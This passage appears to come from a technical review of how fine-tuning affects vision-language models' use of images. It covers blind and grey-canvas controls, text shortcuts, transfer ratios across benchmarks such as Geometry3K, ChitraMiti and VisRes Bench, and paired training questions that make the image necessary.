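The model trained on black images did better on both forms. Xiang and colleagues argue that better reading of diagrams should have narrowed the gap between the two forms, but the gap widened. A gap in points tends to grow when both scores roughly double, so the widening is less striking than it looks. The all-image score was 65% of the all-text score before training and 59% or 62% afterwards. Still, the real images did not help to close the gap by either measure.

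When parts of the training text were deleted as well as the images, Qwen3-VL-4B's highest gain on MathVerse during training fell from 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to almost nothing with all of it deleted. So the gain from blind training comes from the text, but this doesn't show whether the model learned shortcuts or got useful practice at solving problems, because deleting the text removes both.

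Learning the format doesn't explain all of the gain here either. After Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already earning 90% of the format reward, its accuracy on MMK12, a set of school questions with images, rose by another 21.2 points with normal training and 19.1 with blind training, which leaves out the images. On MathVerse, the further gains were 9.6 and 3.9 points. The gain from blind training was therefore 90% of the gain from normal training on MMK12 and 41% on MathVerse.

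### Which visual skills improved

A benchmark score combines many skills, so Ye and colleagues also tested the Geometry3K models on simpler tasks. In one, an image marks a location and the model reads the value there. In another, the question names a point in a coordinate plot, and the model must find it before reading its coordinate. In the third, the model reads a table. Each question comes with two images that have different answers, and the model must get both right, so a model that ignores the image scores zero.

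| Training on Geometry3K | Reading a marked value | Finding a named point | Reading a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (pairs correct, %) | 32.0 | 45.5 | 86.7 |
| real diagrams | +14.3 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| captions | +10.7 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| no image | +10.8 | −1.3 | +2.3 |
| grey canvas | +13.8 | −2.8 | +2.3 |

The 3B model got much better at reading marked values, but training on grey canvases helped almost as much as training on real diagrams. The model hardly improved at finding a named point, though it had plenty of room to. Without the grey-canvas control, a reader could easily take the 14.3-point gain from normal training as evidence that the diagrams had taught the model to read images more accurately.

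Models trained on grey canvases solved slightly fewer pairs than the base model. Each of the three runs lost between 45 and 51 pairs that the base model had solved and gained 22 to 24 others. All three runs had 39 of the lost pairs in common, and they usually gave identical wrong answers. In 14 cases, every run answered 1 when the right answer was −1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so the choice of training images can't be the cause.

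The results for the 7B model were different. Training on real diagrams raised its score at finding a named point by 3.5 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8), while training on grey canvases raised it by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Neither kind of training clearly changed how well the model read marked values. The contrast between the two skills may therefore be specific to the smaller model.

Ye and colleagues also trained the 3B model on 23,542 questions from ViRL39K, a larger and more varied collection. They tested it on a harder task, in which the question only describes the point, for example as the lowest one in the plot. Accuracy rose by about 5 to 9 percentage points after training on real images and 4 to 7 after training on grey canvases, depending on how many points the plot contained. These are averages of two runs without intervals, so the difference between real images and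 grey canvases is uncertain. But because training on grey canvases also raised accuracy, even an improvement at finding things in images isn't proof that a model learned from images.

### A rising score with a declining skill

Normal training can also make a model worse at a visual skill while its benchmark score stays high. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on Geometry3K for 400 steps, with real diagrams throughout, in two separate runs:

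| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 / run 2 (%) | Finding a named point, run 1 / run 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 45.5 / 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 / 42.8 | 47.7 / 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 / 49.6 | 45.0 / 44.7 |
| 400 | 43.6 / 45.3 | 40.7 / 41.3 |

After training, the model was more than twice as accurate on the benchmark, but 4 to 5 points worse at finding a named point. The 95% intervals for both losses exclude zero. Ye and colleagues call this *grounding corrosion*, where grounding means connecting words to the right part of an image.

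The benchmark score gives a partial warning here. It peaked at step 200, when the model was still about as good at finding points as the base model, so stopping there would have avoided most of the loss in that ability. Comparing only steps 100 and 400 would have missed this warning. In the first run, the model got just three more benchmark questions right at step 400 than at step 100, although 137 of its 601 answers had switched between right and wrong.

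The longer training may not have caused the decline. Unlike the 100-step experiment, these runs also trained the vision encoder, used an unfiltered version of the data and rewarded format. There was no blind run of the same length, so the results don't show whether training on real diagrams contributed to the decline or limited it.

### Sensitivity to medical images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) found a similar split between accuracy and use of the image on medical questions. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained with RLVR on text-only medical questions, and one trained with RLVR on questions about medical images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks with the right image, a blank image, and a wrong image taken from another question. *Image sensitivity* is how often the answer changes when the wrong image replaces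 the right one.

| Training | Right image (%) | Blank image (%) | Wrong image (%) | Image sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| text-only RLVR | 56.2 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| image-text RLVR | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 39.8 |

After image-text training, the model's accuracy was slightly higher, with nine more correct answers out of 400, but it changed its answer less often when given the wrong image. The evidence for this drop in sensitivity is stronger than the evidence for the accuracy gain. The trained models come from *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). According to Zafar and colleagues, image-text RLVR raised accuracy by only about 0.16 points in that paper's larger evaluation.

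Zafar and colleagues go too far in interpreting a sensitivity of 39.8% to mean that the other 60.2% of answers ignore the image entirely. Two different chest X-rays can both show normal lungs, and a model that uses both images correctly will then give the same answer.

Sensitivity also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. The paper reports how often the wrong image turned a right answer wrong and how often it turned a wrong answer right, so the remaining changes must be between two wrong answers. These fell from about 7.4% of questions to 3.3%, which accounts for roughly half of the drop in sensitivity. Part of the drop may therefore reflect less erratic guessing rather than less use of the images.

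The results are more worrying on PMC-VQA, whose training set supplied the image-text questions. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, but it rose more with a blank image (29% to 48%) and with the wrong one (25% to 44%). The model seems to have learned a text shortcut, although 100 questions is a small sample. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, accuracy rose from 54% to 63% with the right image and stayed at 44% with a blank one. Sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%, so the trained model changed its answers less often, even though the right image helped it more than before.

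The paper's most surprising result could easily be chance. The text-only model scored 65% on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better.

The study's training sets differ in more than their images, so it isn't a two-by-two experiment. Huang and colleagues trained the text-only model on about 16,500 questions from medical exams and similar sources, and the image-text model on about 115,000 questions from PMC-VQA, which GPT-3.5 wrote from figures and captions in research papers. Text-only RLVR raised average accuracy on six medical image benchmarks from 53.5% to 54.9%, more than image-text RLVR did. Better questions in the text-only set could explain that advantage. A matched control would train on the PMC-VQA questions with the images blanked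 out.

### When a blind gain is a real skill

The researchers behind several of these studies treat a large blind gain mainly as a warning sign. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Reasoner*, see gains from text-only training as good news. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who introduced inoculation.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate worked solutions to 114,000 text problems in mathematics, science and programming, and then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 text mathematics problems. The resulting model, X-Reasoner, improved on several tests with images:

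| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain on all questions (points) | Gain without text-solvable questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 53.0 | 56.4 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7 | 43.0 | +4.3 | +3.0 |
| MathVista | 62.8 | 69.0 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| MathVision | 25.0 | 29.6 | +4.6 | +3.2 |

On MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista, X-Reasoner also beat models of similar size that other teams had trained on multimodal reasoning data.

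To check for shortcuts, Liu and colleagues had the original model and X-Reasoner answer each question three times without the image, and removed the questions that the models consistently got right. The last column shows that X-Reasoner still did better than the original model on the rest. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned "authentic multimodal reasoning".

If the scores before and after filtering are comparable, the questions the filter removed account for about 40% of the extra correct answers on MMMU-Pro and MathVision, and about two thirds on MathVista. X-Reasoner's own blind answers helped decide which questions to remove, so it was bound to do well on them. The filter is also lenient, like the one Shin and colleagues used. But X-Reasoner never trained on questions from these benchmarks' image datasets, so it had much less chance to learn their particular patterns.

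The best explanation is probably that X-Reasoner became better at reasoning and could apply this to what it already saw in the images. In one example, it went through every bar in a chart, while the original model overlooked some. The 2025 paper *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* describes a similar effect in geometry. Supervised training on text alone improved models' scores on perception questions, and the models were more likely to have rechecked their work on the questions they newly got right.

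In the dining room example, a model that had learned from text to check its work might recount the chairs and correct its answer from 4 to 2. It would answer questions about the room better without having learned anything new about combining words and video, since the same habit would help with a problem written entirely in words. Checking its work is a useful skill, distinct from learning the answer format or a text shortcut.

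Larger models can also benefit from text-only training. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, reports that reinforcement learning on text raised accuracy by 5 points on MMMU and by 12 on the vision version of MMMU-Pro. That version puts the question inside the image, so the model has very little text to guess from.

These experiments show that text-only training can improve scores on image tests, but they don't show how much more the same training would have helped with images. Measuring that would require comparing X-Reasoner with a model trained on equivalent problems with pictures. Ye and colleagues made such a comparison on Geometry3K, where training with the real diagrams raised scores about 10 points more than blind training did.

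Text-only training can also weaken perception. In *VOLD* (2025), it raised a model's score on the reasoning parts of MMStar from 53.5% to 55.9% but lowered its score on the perception parts from 58.4% to 54.4%. A model trained on images for reasoning showed the same pattern, so the missing images may not be the cause. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gain in reasoning (9.59 points) and a smaller loss in perception (0.96 points) for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. It recommends training mostly on text, then adding a shorter round of reinforcement learning with sound and video, which improved the perception score.

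## Judging transfer when accuracy stays low

A model can nearly triple its score on a benchmark and still get two thirds of the questions wrong. Such a result can sound excellent or poor depending on how someone reports the gain, as can any improvement on a shifted test.

### Ways to express a gain

The *transfer ratio* compares the gains on two tests:

*transfer ratio = gain on the shifted test / gain on the benchmark's own test*

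If fine-tuning adds 20 points on the benchmark and 10 on a shifted test, the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.5. The video model that Shin and colleagues trained on SSv2 had a ratio of 0 on Perception Test and 0.29 on AoTBench. The ratio doesn't show the model's final accuracy. A model that goes from 5% to 15% on the shifted test can have the same ratio as one that goes from 60% to 70%.

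The *share of remaining error removed* takes the starting point into account:

*share removed = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (ceiling − accuracy before)*

In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues use the Perfection Gap Factor, which is the share of the gap between a model's original score and the ceiling that fine-tuning closes. The ceiling is the best achievable score, usually taken to be 100%. If the ceiling is 95%, a rise from 90% to 93% closes 60% of the gap, while a rise from 40% to 50% closes only 18%.

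The measure becomes very sensitive near the ceiling. A drop from 98% to 97% with a ceiling of 99% gives −1. The paper gives −0.5, which would be right for a ceiling of 100%. The value can't exceed 1, but on a test of 200 questions it can fall to −199, so one task with nearly perfect accuracy could dominate an average. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore add up gains and losses separately. The measure is much steadier at low scores because the denominator is large.

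Relative gains can make a small improvement look large. A model that goes from 2% to 6% accuracy has tripled its score, but it answers only four more questions in a hundred correctly. That whole gain could come from a few replies that were unreadable before fine-tuning and became readable after it.

Subtracting chance accuracy from both scores before taking their ratio doesn't help if the model starts close to chance. The corrected ratio for blind accuracy has the same problem. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, a model that improves from 26% to 32% increases its advantage over guessing sevenfold. If it had started at 25.5%, the increase would be fourteenfold.

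It's safer to estimate how many answers the model knows. If it knows a share *k* and guesses the rest, with a chance level of *c*, then

*k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)*

For the model in the example, *k* rises from about 1% to 9%. Small errors in the starting score barely change this difference.

### ChitraMiti

Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026), in *ChitraMiti*, report a case where these measures disagree. They built a set of 12,874 plane geometry problems in Bengali by having a language model translate English ones, and kept the original computer-drawn diagrams. Their shifted test, NCTB-500, has 500 problems from scanned Bengali school textbooks. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 11,231 of the translated problems and gave it the diagram and the question in both tests:

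| | ChitraMiti | Textbook pages |
|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning (%) | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| after fine-tuning (%) | 34.2 | 23.6 |
| gain (points) | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| score after / score before | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| share of remaining error removed (%) | 25 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, not fine-tuned (%) | 28.7 | 35.0 |

Although the transfer ratio is 0.65, the fine-tuned model still gets more than three quarters of the textbook problems wrong, and fine-tuning removed only 15% of its errors on them. The ratio is also imprecise. If the four scores have independent sampling errors, its 95% interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9, not counting variation between training runs.

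The fine-tuned model scores 5.5 points higher than Gemma-4-26B, a larger model without this training, on ChitraMiti but 11.4 points lower on the textbook pages. The textbook problems don't seem to be harder in general, since four of the five untuned models in the main comparison scored higher on them than on ChitraMiti. Reza and colleagues caution that the textbooks are public, so these models may have seen the problems during pretraining.

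They did not run a blind control after fine-tuning. They tested the untuned models on each question with the diagram, with the diagram and a written description, and with the description alone, but never on the question by itself. They tested the fine-tuned model only with the diagram and question. Its vision-blind gap is therefore unknown, and its gains could come partly from text shortcuts. The change of test makes shortcuts specific to the translated problems less likely. However, both tests are about Bengali school geometry, and common answers such as 90 degrees may be good guesses in both. Also, 181 of the 500 textbook questions ask for definitions, and a model may be able to answer some of these without the diagram.

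The gains may also come from learning the format. The prompt asks for only the final answer, and the study limited replies to 64 tokens, so a model that explains its reasoning first may be cut off before it reaches the answer. This might be why Qwen3.5-4B started at 12.7% while Qwen3-VL-8B, an older but larger model, scored 27.0%. Learning the format could also limit the textbook score, since the textbook answers are in prose and average 164 characters, and a model that has learned to reply with a bare number might lose marks.

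Reza and colleagues suggest that the transfer shows ChitraMiti captures "reasoning patterns rather than artifacts of its synthetic construction". The results fit this explanation, but they also fit a model that learned to answer briefly in Bengali and guess common values. Testing the model without the diagrams, before and after fine-tuning, would help distinguish between the two explanations. Testing the fine-tuned model on the written descriptions would show whether it had become better at solving problems when it didn't have to read a diagram.

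### VisRes Bench

Text shortcuts are much less of a concern in *VisRes Bench*, even though its final scores are also low. In its first level, part of a photograph is missing and the model has to choose the right piece from four candidates, or most of a street scene is covered and the model has to find the complete version. All questions in a subtask can use the same instructions, so the wording gives no clue to the answer. Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *VisRes Bench*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100,000 images per subtask:

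| Subtask | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | People (%) | Share of the gap to people closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scene, 50% covered | 24.9 | 52.2 | 27.3 | 96.1 | 38 |
| missing piece, rotated | 25.5 | 50.8 | 25.3 | 92.0 | 38 |
| missing piece, unaltered photograph | 24.3 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 94.1 | 27 |
| missing piece, changed brightness | 23.7 | 39.8 | 16.1 | 85.6 | 26 |
| scene, 80% covered | 23.9 | 38.6 | 14.7 | 98.0 | 20 |
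| missing piece, blurred | 23.9 | 37.5 | 13.6 | 84.3 | 23 |
| missing piece, edges only | 25.1 | 33.2 | 8.1 | 82.6 | 14 |

The reported average rose from 24.5% to 43.7%, a gain of 19.2 points, but the seven scores after fine-tuning average 42.1%, which would make the gain 17.7 points. People averaged about 91%. By the formula for *k*, the share of questions the model could answer without guessing rose from essentially zero to about a quarter.

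Familiarity with the question type probably explains little of the fine-tuned model's improvement. When Malagurski Törtei and colleagues showed other models two solved examples, those models' scores on the missing-piece tasks rose by a few points at most. The fine-tuned model must have learned to use something in the images.

It may not have learned to complete photographs, though. For most of the missing-piece tasks, the researchers chose as wrong answers the three pieces, out of 64 candidates, that looked most like the right one. The right piece therefore resembles all three wrong ones, which may resemble each other less, so a model could learn to pick the piece most like the others without looking at the photograph. In the covered scenes, the wrong options are views from slightly different positions along the same street, so the right view may often be in the middle of the sequence. Showing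 the model only the candidates would test for both shortcuts, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

Malagurski Törtei and colleagues conclude that geometric cues are the easiest to learn, because the largest gains were on rotated pieces and half-covered scenes. But Gemini 2.5 scored 57.1% on half-covered scenes without fine-tuning, more than on any other first-level subtask, so that subtask may have been easier to begin with. The team tested the fine-tuned model only on the kinds of task it had trained on, and without a shifted test we can't calculate a transfer ratio.

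### Training on one task and testing on others

Testing a model on many tasks besides the one it trained on shows more than a single ratio does. In *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025) built tasks that combine a visual skill with a textual one. In some, the model reads an image of a problem from a text benchmark, such as GSM8K (grade-school maths) or ARC (science questions), and solves it. In others, it counts objects in photographs or plays one of two card games. In Sort, it finds where a new card belongs in an ordered row, and in Sum, it adds up card values under certain conditions.

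They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B on six sets of images, pairing each image with a solution the model had written when given the same problem as text. The first row below shows accuracy before fine-tuning, and the others show the change in points:

| Training data | GSM8K | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | MATH | CV-Bench counting | COCO-Count | Sort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
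| none (%) | 63.6 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 36.4 | 61.6 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K | +3.3 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.1 | −3.6 | +3.3 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| ARC | +3.4 | +10.7 | +3.7 | +3.7 | −1.6 | +3.2 | +0.9 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| MATH | +1.4 | +4.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +2.4 | +2.7 | −0.6 | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| COCO-Count | −5.8 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.6 | −3.4 | −15.1 | +9.1 | +5.0 | −10.0 |
| Sort | +4.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +18.6 | +3.1 |
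| Sum | +2.6 | +2.3 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.8 | +4.2 | +1.0 | +15.9 | +60.6 |

Training on Sum raised the score on Sum by 60.6 points and the score on Sort by 15.9, a transfer ratio of 0.26. No other test changed by more than about 4 points. Training on Sort and testing on Sum gave a ratio of 0.17. Both games require the model to recognise cards, but that skill alone evidently isn't enough to do well at Sum.

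Ontalvilla and colleagues see the small gains on other tasks as a sign that the model got better at combining skills in general. Another possible explanation is that every kind of training taught the model something about laying out an answer. In the CV-Bench column, five different kinds of training, none involving photographs, all raised the counting score by 2.7 to 4.2 points.

Format may also help explain the worst result in the matrix. After fine-tuning on COCO-Count, the model scored 15.1 points lower on counting in CV-Bench. COCO-Count answers are numbers, while CV-Bench is multiple choice and its scoring program checks for a letter. A model trained to answer with a number could count correctly and still be marked wrong. Rescoring the saved replies with a more lenient program would show how often this happened.

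The matrix also shows that the transfer ratio means very little when the gain on the trained benchmark is small. Training on MATH raised the MATH score by 2.4 points and the ARC-Easy score by 4.3, which gives a ratio of 1.8. But the MATH test has 500 problems, so the 2.4-point gain is only 12 more correct answers.

### Whether larger models transfer more

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured transfer with facts that no model could have learned beforehand. They invented 100 people, each with a name, portraits and written descriptions of their appearance. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to name a person from either the portraits or the descriptions, then tested the models on new portraits and new descriptions.

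Models trained on descriptions named everyone from new descriptions but only about 35% of people from portraits. Models trained on portraits named everyone from new portraits and 62% to 68% of people from descriptions. The models had no information about the names before training, so these percentages are effectively transfer ratios.

Increasing the model's size from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy in both modalities but left the rate of transfer nearly unchanged. Varying the portraits or descriptions during training had a similar effect, although accuracy in the untrained modality sometimes kept rising after accuracy in the trained one reached its maximum. The rate improved when Wen and colleagues also trained the model to caption other images from the same collection, but not when they used ordinary photographs instead.

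The ratio would therefore not reflect much of the benefit of a larger model. If one model scores 40% on the modality it trained on and 14% on the other, and a larger one scores 80% and 28%, both have a ratio of 0.35, even though the larger one recognises twice as many people.

Sachdeva and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL separately on each of 13 visual tasks from BLINK, such as judging depth or solving jigsaws, and tested each fine-tuned model on all 13. Average positive transfer rose from the 3-billion to the 32-billion-parameter model, while negative transfer showed no consistent trend. In the largest model, training on any one of a group of nine tasks helped with the other eight. The largest such groups in the smaller models had three or four tasks.

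These findings are compatible. Sachdeva and colleagues measure the share of remaining error removed on the other tasks, without dividing it by the gain on the training task. If a larger model learns the training task better and passes on the same proportion, their measure will rise but the ratio will stay the same. The experiments also test the transfer of different things, since recognising invented people depends on memorised facts and judging depth is a skill.

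Training on semantic correspondence, which means matching the same part on two different objects, helped other tasks more than average at every model size. Training on functional correspondence, which means matching parts that serve the same purpose, did more harm than average. For two target tasks, training the 7-billion-parameter model on a selection of other tasks gave better results than training it on the target itself, though the researchers call this finding preliminary.

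Transfer to video was weaker. Training the models to count things in photographs removed 14% of the 3-billion-parameter model's remaining error on VSI-Bench's counting questions, but only 5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. Most of the other values were within a few points of zero.

Format could also explain some of the transfer between BLINK tasks, since all of them are multiple choice and the researchers copied BLINK's response formats in their training data. They acknowledge that multiple choice may hide patterns that would appear in open-ended answers.

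### Why a score stays low

When a score levels off far below the ceiling, people often conclude that the model can't learn the task. Other explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| too little data | train on larger or more varied sets | accuracy on new questions keeps rising |
| frozen image encoder | train the encoder as well | accuracy rises with the same data |
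| weak image encoder | train a small classifier on the encoder's output | the classifier also fails |
| noisy labels | have people answer the questions and check disputed answers | people disagree with the answer key |
| missing skill | test each skill separately | one skill is weak even by itself |

Accuracy on the training questions helps test the first explanation. If the model answers 95% of them correctly but only 40% of new ones, it has memorised the training set, and more varied examples may help. If it scores about 40% on both, more of the same data probably won't help much. Wen and colleagues found an example of the first case. A model that repeatedly saw a single portrait of each person began to get worse after 25 passes, whereas one that saw a new portrait on every pass kept improving. Neither *ChitraMiti* nor *VisRes Bench* reports results for smaller training sets, so it's unclear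 whether adding data was still improving their models.

A failed classifier points to a weak encoder only if the same classifier can succeed with a better encoder, since the classifier itself may be too simple. Image resolution is worth checking first because it requires no training. On the first level of VisRes, increasing the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side raised GPT-5's score from 45.2% to 56.5%, still far below people's scores. Another check is to replace the image with a complete description. This raised Gemma-4-26B's score on ChitraMiti from 28.7% to 34.0%, and on the textbook pages from 35.0% to 42.8%. It still got most of the problems wrong, so reading diagrams probably isn't its main difficulty, though the fine-tuned model may be different.

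People score around 90% on VisRes, which shows that its labels are mostly correct. Reza and colleagues report no human score for the textbook problems. All five untuned models in their main comparison failed on 325 of the 500 problems. Gemma-4-26B solved the other 175, so no other model solved a problem that Gemma missed, even though Qwen3-VL-8B solved 165.

That would be very unlikely if the models' mistakes were even partly random. It could mean that many of the 325 problems have faulty or unscorable answers, but the published counts may also be wrong. The paper gives Gemma's accuracy on the 40 triangle problems as 33.9%, which no whole number of right answers can produce. If only 175 answers can be scored as correct, the highest possible accuracy is 35%, and fine-tuning removed 55% of the avoidable error instead of 15%.

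### Finding the missing skill

A low score can come from a weak visual skill, a weak textual skill or a failure to combine the two. Ontalvilla and colleagues separate these causes by running each task in three versions. In the *direct* version, the model gets the image and the question. In the *cascaded* version, it first describes the image in writing, then solves the problem from that description in a second call. In the *oracle* version, it gets a correct written description of the image.

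| Model and task | Direct (%) | Cascaded (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, Sum | 11.3 | 44.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Sum | 51.8 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, COCO-Count | 66.4 | 70.3 | 99.5 |

Llama loses 38 points on Sum even when the cards are correctly identified, another 18 because it misreads them, and 33 more because it doesn't combine reading the cards with working out the answer on its own. Qwen's errors on Sum come almost entirely from the arithmetic and the rules. On COCO-Count, it can count a written list almost perfectly but fails to find all the objects in an image.

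After fine-tuning on Sum, Llama scored 71.9% with the images, above its original oracle score, so the training must have improved more than its ability to combine skills. Llama probably also learned the rules of the game. In Ontalvilla and colleagues' matrix, the model trained on Sum scored 60.6% on Sort, above the original cascaded score of 57.6%. This is an exception to their statement that the gap between direct and cascaded scores closes fully only when the training and test data come from the same dataset. On the printed problems, even training on the same dataset didn't close the gap.

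A model can do well on separate skills and still fail a task that uses one of them many times. The second level of VisRes shows a grid of eight pictures and asks which of four others completes it. GPT-5 counted the objects in a single picture correctly 94.2% of the time. It solved 85.0% of the puzzles when they were described in words, but only about half when they were shown as images. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues attribute this gap to trouble turning visual input into symbols. But if GPT-5's counting errors were independent, it would read all 12 pictures correctly only 49% of the time, so small perception errors could explain much of the gap on counting puzzles. Perception is clearly a problem on puzzles about the direction objects face, since GPT-5 identified the direction in a single picture only 49.6% of the time.

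The MATHLENS benchmark, introduced in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, shows how the obstacle can change during training. It has 926 geometry problems, each with a diagram, an equivalent description in words and about seven simple questions about what the diagram shows. These are the scores of two published models, both based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after each stage of their training:

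| Model | Training so far | Description (%) | Original diagram (%) | Redrawn diagram (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | none | 38.9 | 34.7 | 33.2 |
| Revisual-R1 | supervised, text only | 62.3 | 43.8 | 39.2 |
| Revisual-R1 | then reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Vision-R1 | supervised, with images | 35.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 |
| Vision-R1 | then reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 44.5 | 36.0 |

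Text-only training raised Revisual-R1's score by 23.4 points on the descriptions but only 6.0 on the redrawn diagrams. Before training, it could solve few of the problems in either form. Afterwards, the larger obstacle was reading the diagrams or using what it read. Reinforcement learning then added 6.6 points on the redrawn diagrams and just 1.5 on the descriptions.

Vision-R1 shows why the shifted test matters. After supervised training with images, its score on the original diagrams was almost unchanged, but its score on new drawings of the same problems fell by 6.4 points. Its answers also became less consistent when the researchers flipped diagrams, renamed points or added lines. Reinforcement learning then raised the score on the new drawings above its level before supervised training.

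Perceptual skills improved unevenly. After both stages of training, Revisual-R1 identified the size of an angle 87.8% of the time, up from 68.1%. Its score for recognising segments of equal length rose only from 57.4% to 60.3%, and guessing would give 50%. The models differ in their data and settings as well as in the type of training, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the gains. Training copies of the same model in each way on matched data would test that.

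As perception and reasoning improved, a growing share of the remaining errors fell into a category the paper calls multimodal-specific, where the model answers the simple questions about the diagram correctly and solves the problem from the description, but fails with the diagram itself. This looks like a failure to combine skills, though some of these errors may be due to chance. Most models answered each version only once, and a model that solves a problem about half the time could succeed with the description and fail with the diagram. Repeating both versions several times would show how many of these failures are consistent.

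## Training data that make the image necessary

Training on grey canvases had reproduced about half the normal gain on Geometry3K, so Ye and colleagues built training questions whose wording gives almost no clue to the answer. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that fine-tuning can teach a model to use an image, though only for one kind of image.

### One question, two scenes

The images are plots of labelled points. One plot has eight points and comes with the question "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. A program redraws the plot with K8 moved to (6, −1) and everything else unchanged. K8 is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. The question is the same both times, so its wording alone cannot predict both answers.

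A model that always answers −1 still gets 50% on this pair if each question counts separately. *Pair accuracy*, which Ye and colleagues also used to test the Geometry3K models, gives credit only when both answers are right:

*pair accuracy = (1/N) · Σ Cₐ · C_b*

Here N is the number of pairs, Cₐ is 1 if the answer for the first image is right and 0 if it's wrong, and C_b is defined the same way for the second image. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most probable answer will give the same answer for both images, so at least one of the two values is 0 in every pair, which makes every product and the score 0.

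This argument applies to any text shortcut, including ones nobody has noticed, which is an advantage over filtering. It doesn't hold if the model picks its answers at random, since two different guesses could both be right by chance. Pair accuracy is also a strict measure for models that use the image, since a model that gets 90% of single questions right, with independent mistakes, solves only 81% of pairs.

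Ye and colleagues made 2,880 training questions from 720 scenes with 8 or 12 points. Half ask for a coordinate of a point that the question only describes, as with K8, and half ask for the label of such a point. Each scene has two versions. In a third of these pairs, the described point moves; in another third, a different point fits the description; and in the rest, the image changes but the answer doesn't. The two versions are separate questions in training, with the usual reward for correctness and layout.

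The questions also have to be learnable. The training method compares five answers to the same question, so correctness can teach the model something only if some are right and others wrong. If each answer has probability *p* of being right, the probability of such a mixture is

*1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵*

This is 94% when *p* is 0.5 but 23% when *p* is 0.05. Before training, Ye and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer every question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. Without the image, 133 of 46,080 answers were right. With the image, the model gave both right and wrong answers to 93% of the questions and answered them correctly more often than without it. VisNec searches an existing dataset for questions that the image helps answer, whereas Ye and colleagues wrote their questions so that the image would help.

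### What the model learned

They trained the 7B model for 100 steps with the vision encoder frozen and tested it on plots with 20 points, more than in any training plot. A copy trained for 30 steps with a grey canvas in place of every plot served as the blind control. All four columns show accuracy with real test images, counting single questions rather than pairs:

| Task on 20-point plots | Untrained (%) | Grey canvases, step 30 (%) | Real plots, step 30 (%) | Real plots, step 100 (%) |
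|---|---|---|---|---|
| read a coordinate of a described point | 42.5 | 38.5 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| read a coordinate of a named point | 62.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| read a coordinate of a named point marked by an arrow | 61.0 | 64.0 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| give the label of a described point | 82.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

Accuracy on described points rose by 45 percentage points (95% interval 36.5 to 54). In four pairs of runs with different random seeds, the models trained on real plots scored 73% to 76% at step 30. Those trained on grey canvases scored 35% to 42%, no better than the untrained model.

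The model trained on real plots scored zero on described points when tested with a grey canvas. This is partly luck, because it answered "0" every time, and 0 is not one of the 14 coordinates that occur. A guess of one of those 14 would be right about 7% of the time.

The model improved at both finding the right point and reading its position. On 35 of the 200 test questions, the untrained model could not name the described point, and it got only 5 of those coordinates right. After 30 training steps on real plots, it got 22 of the 35 right. Ye and colleagues also trained models to read the coordinates of named points and to label described ones, but never both in one question. Those models evidently learned to combine the two skills, since they scored 69.5% to 72% on described points, only about 4 percentage points below models trained on the combined question.

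The test of finding named points checks the effect of the new training data on different plots, because the test is older than those data and shares no scenes with them. Long training with Geometry3K had lowered the smaller model's score on this test. With the new data, pair accuracy on its 600 pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%, which cut the error rate by 78%. At step 30, training on real plots had raised pair accuracy by 16.2 points, while training on grey canvases had raised it by 0.2.

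### Adding the answer in words

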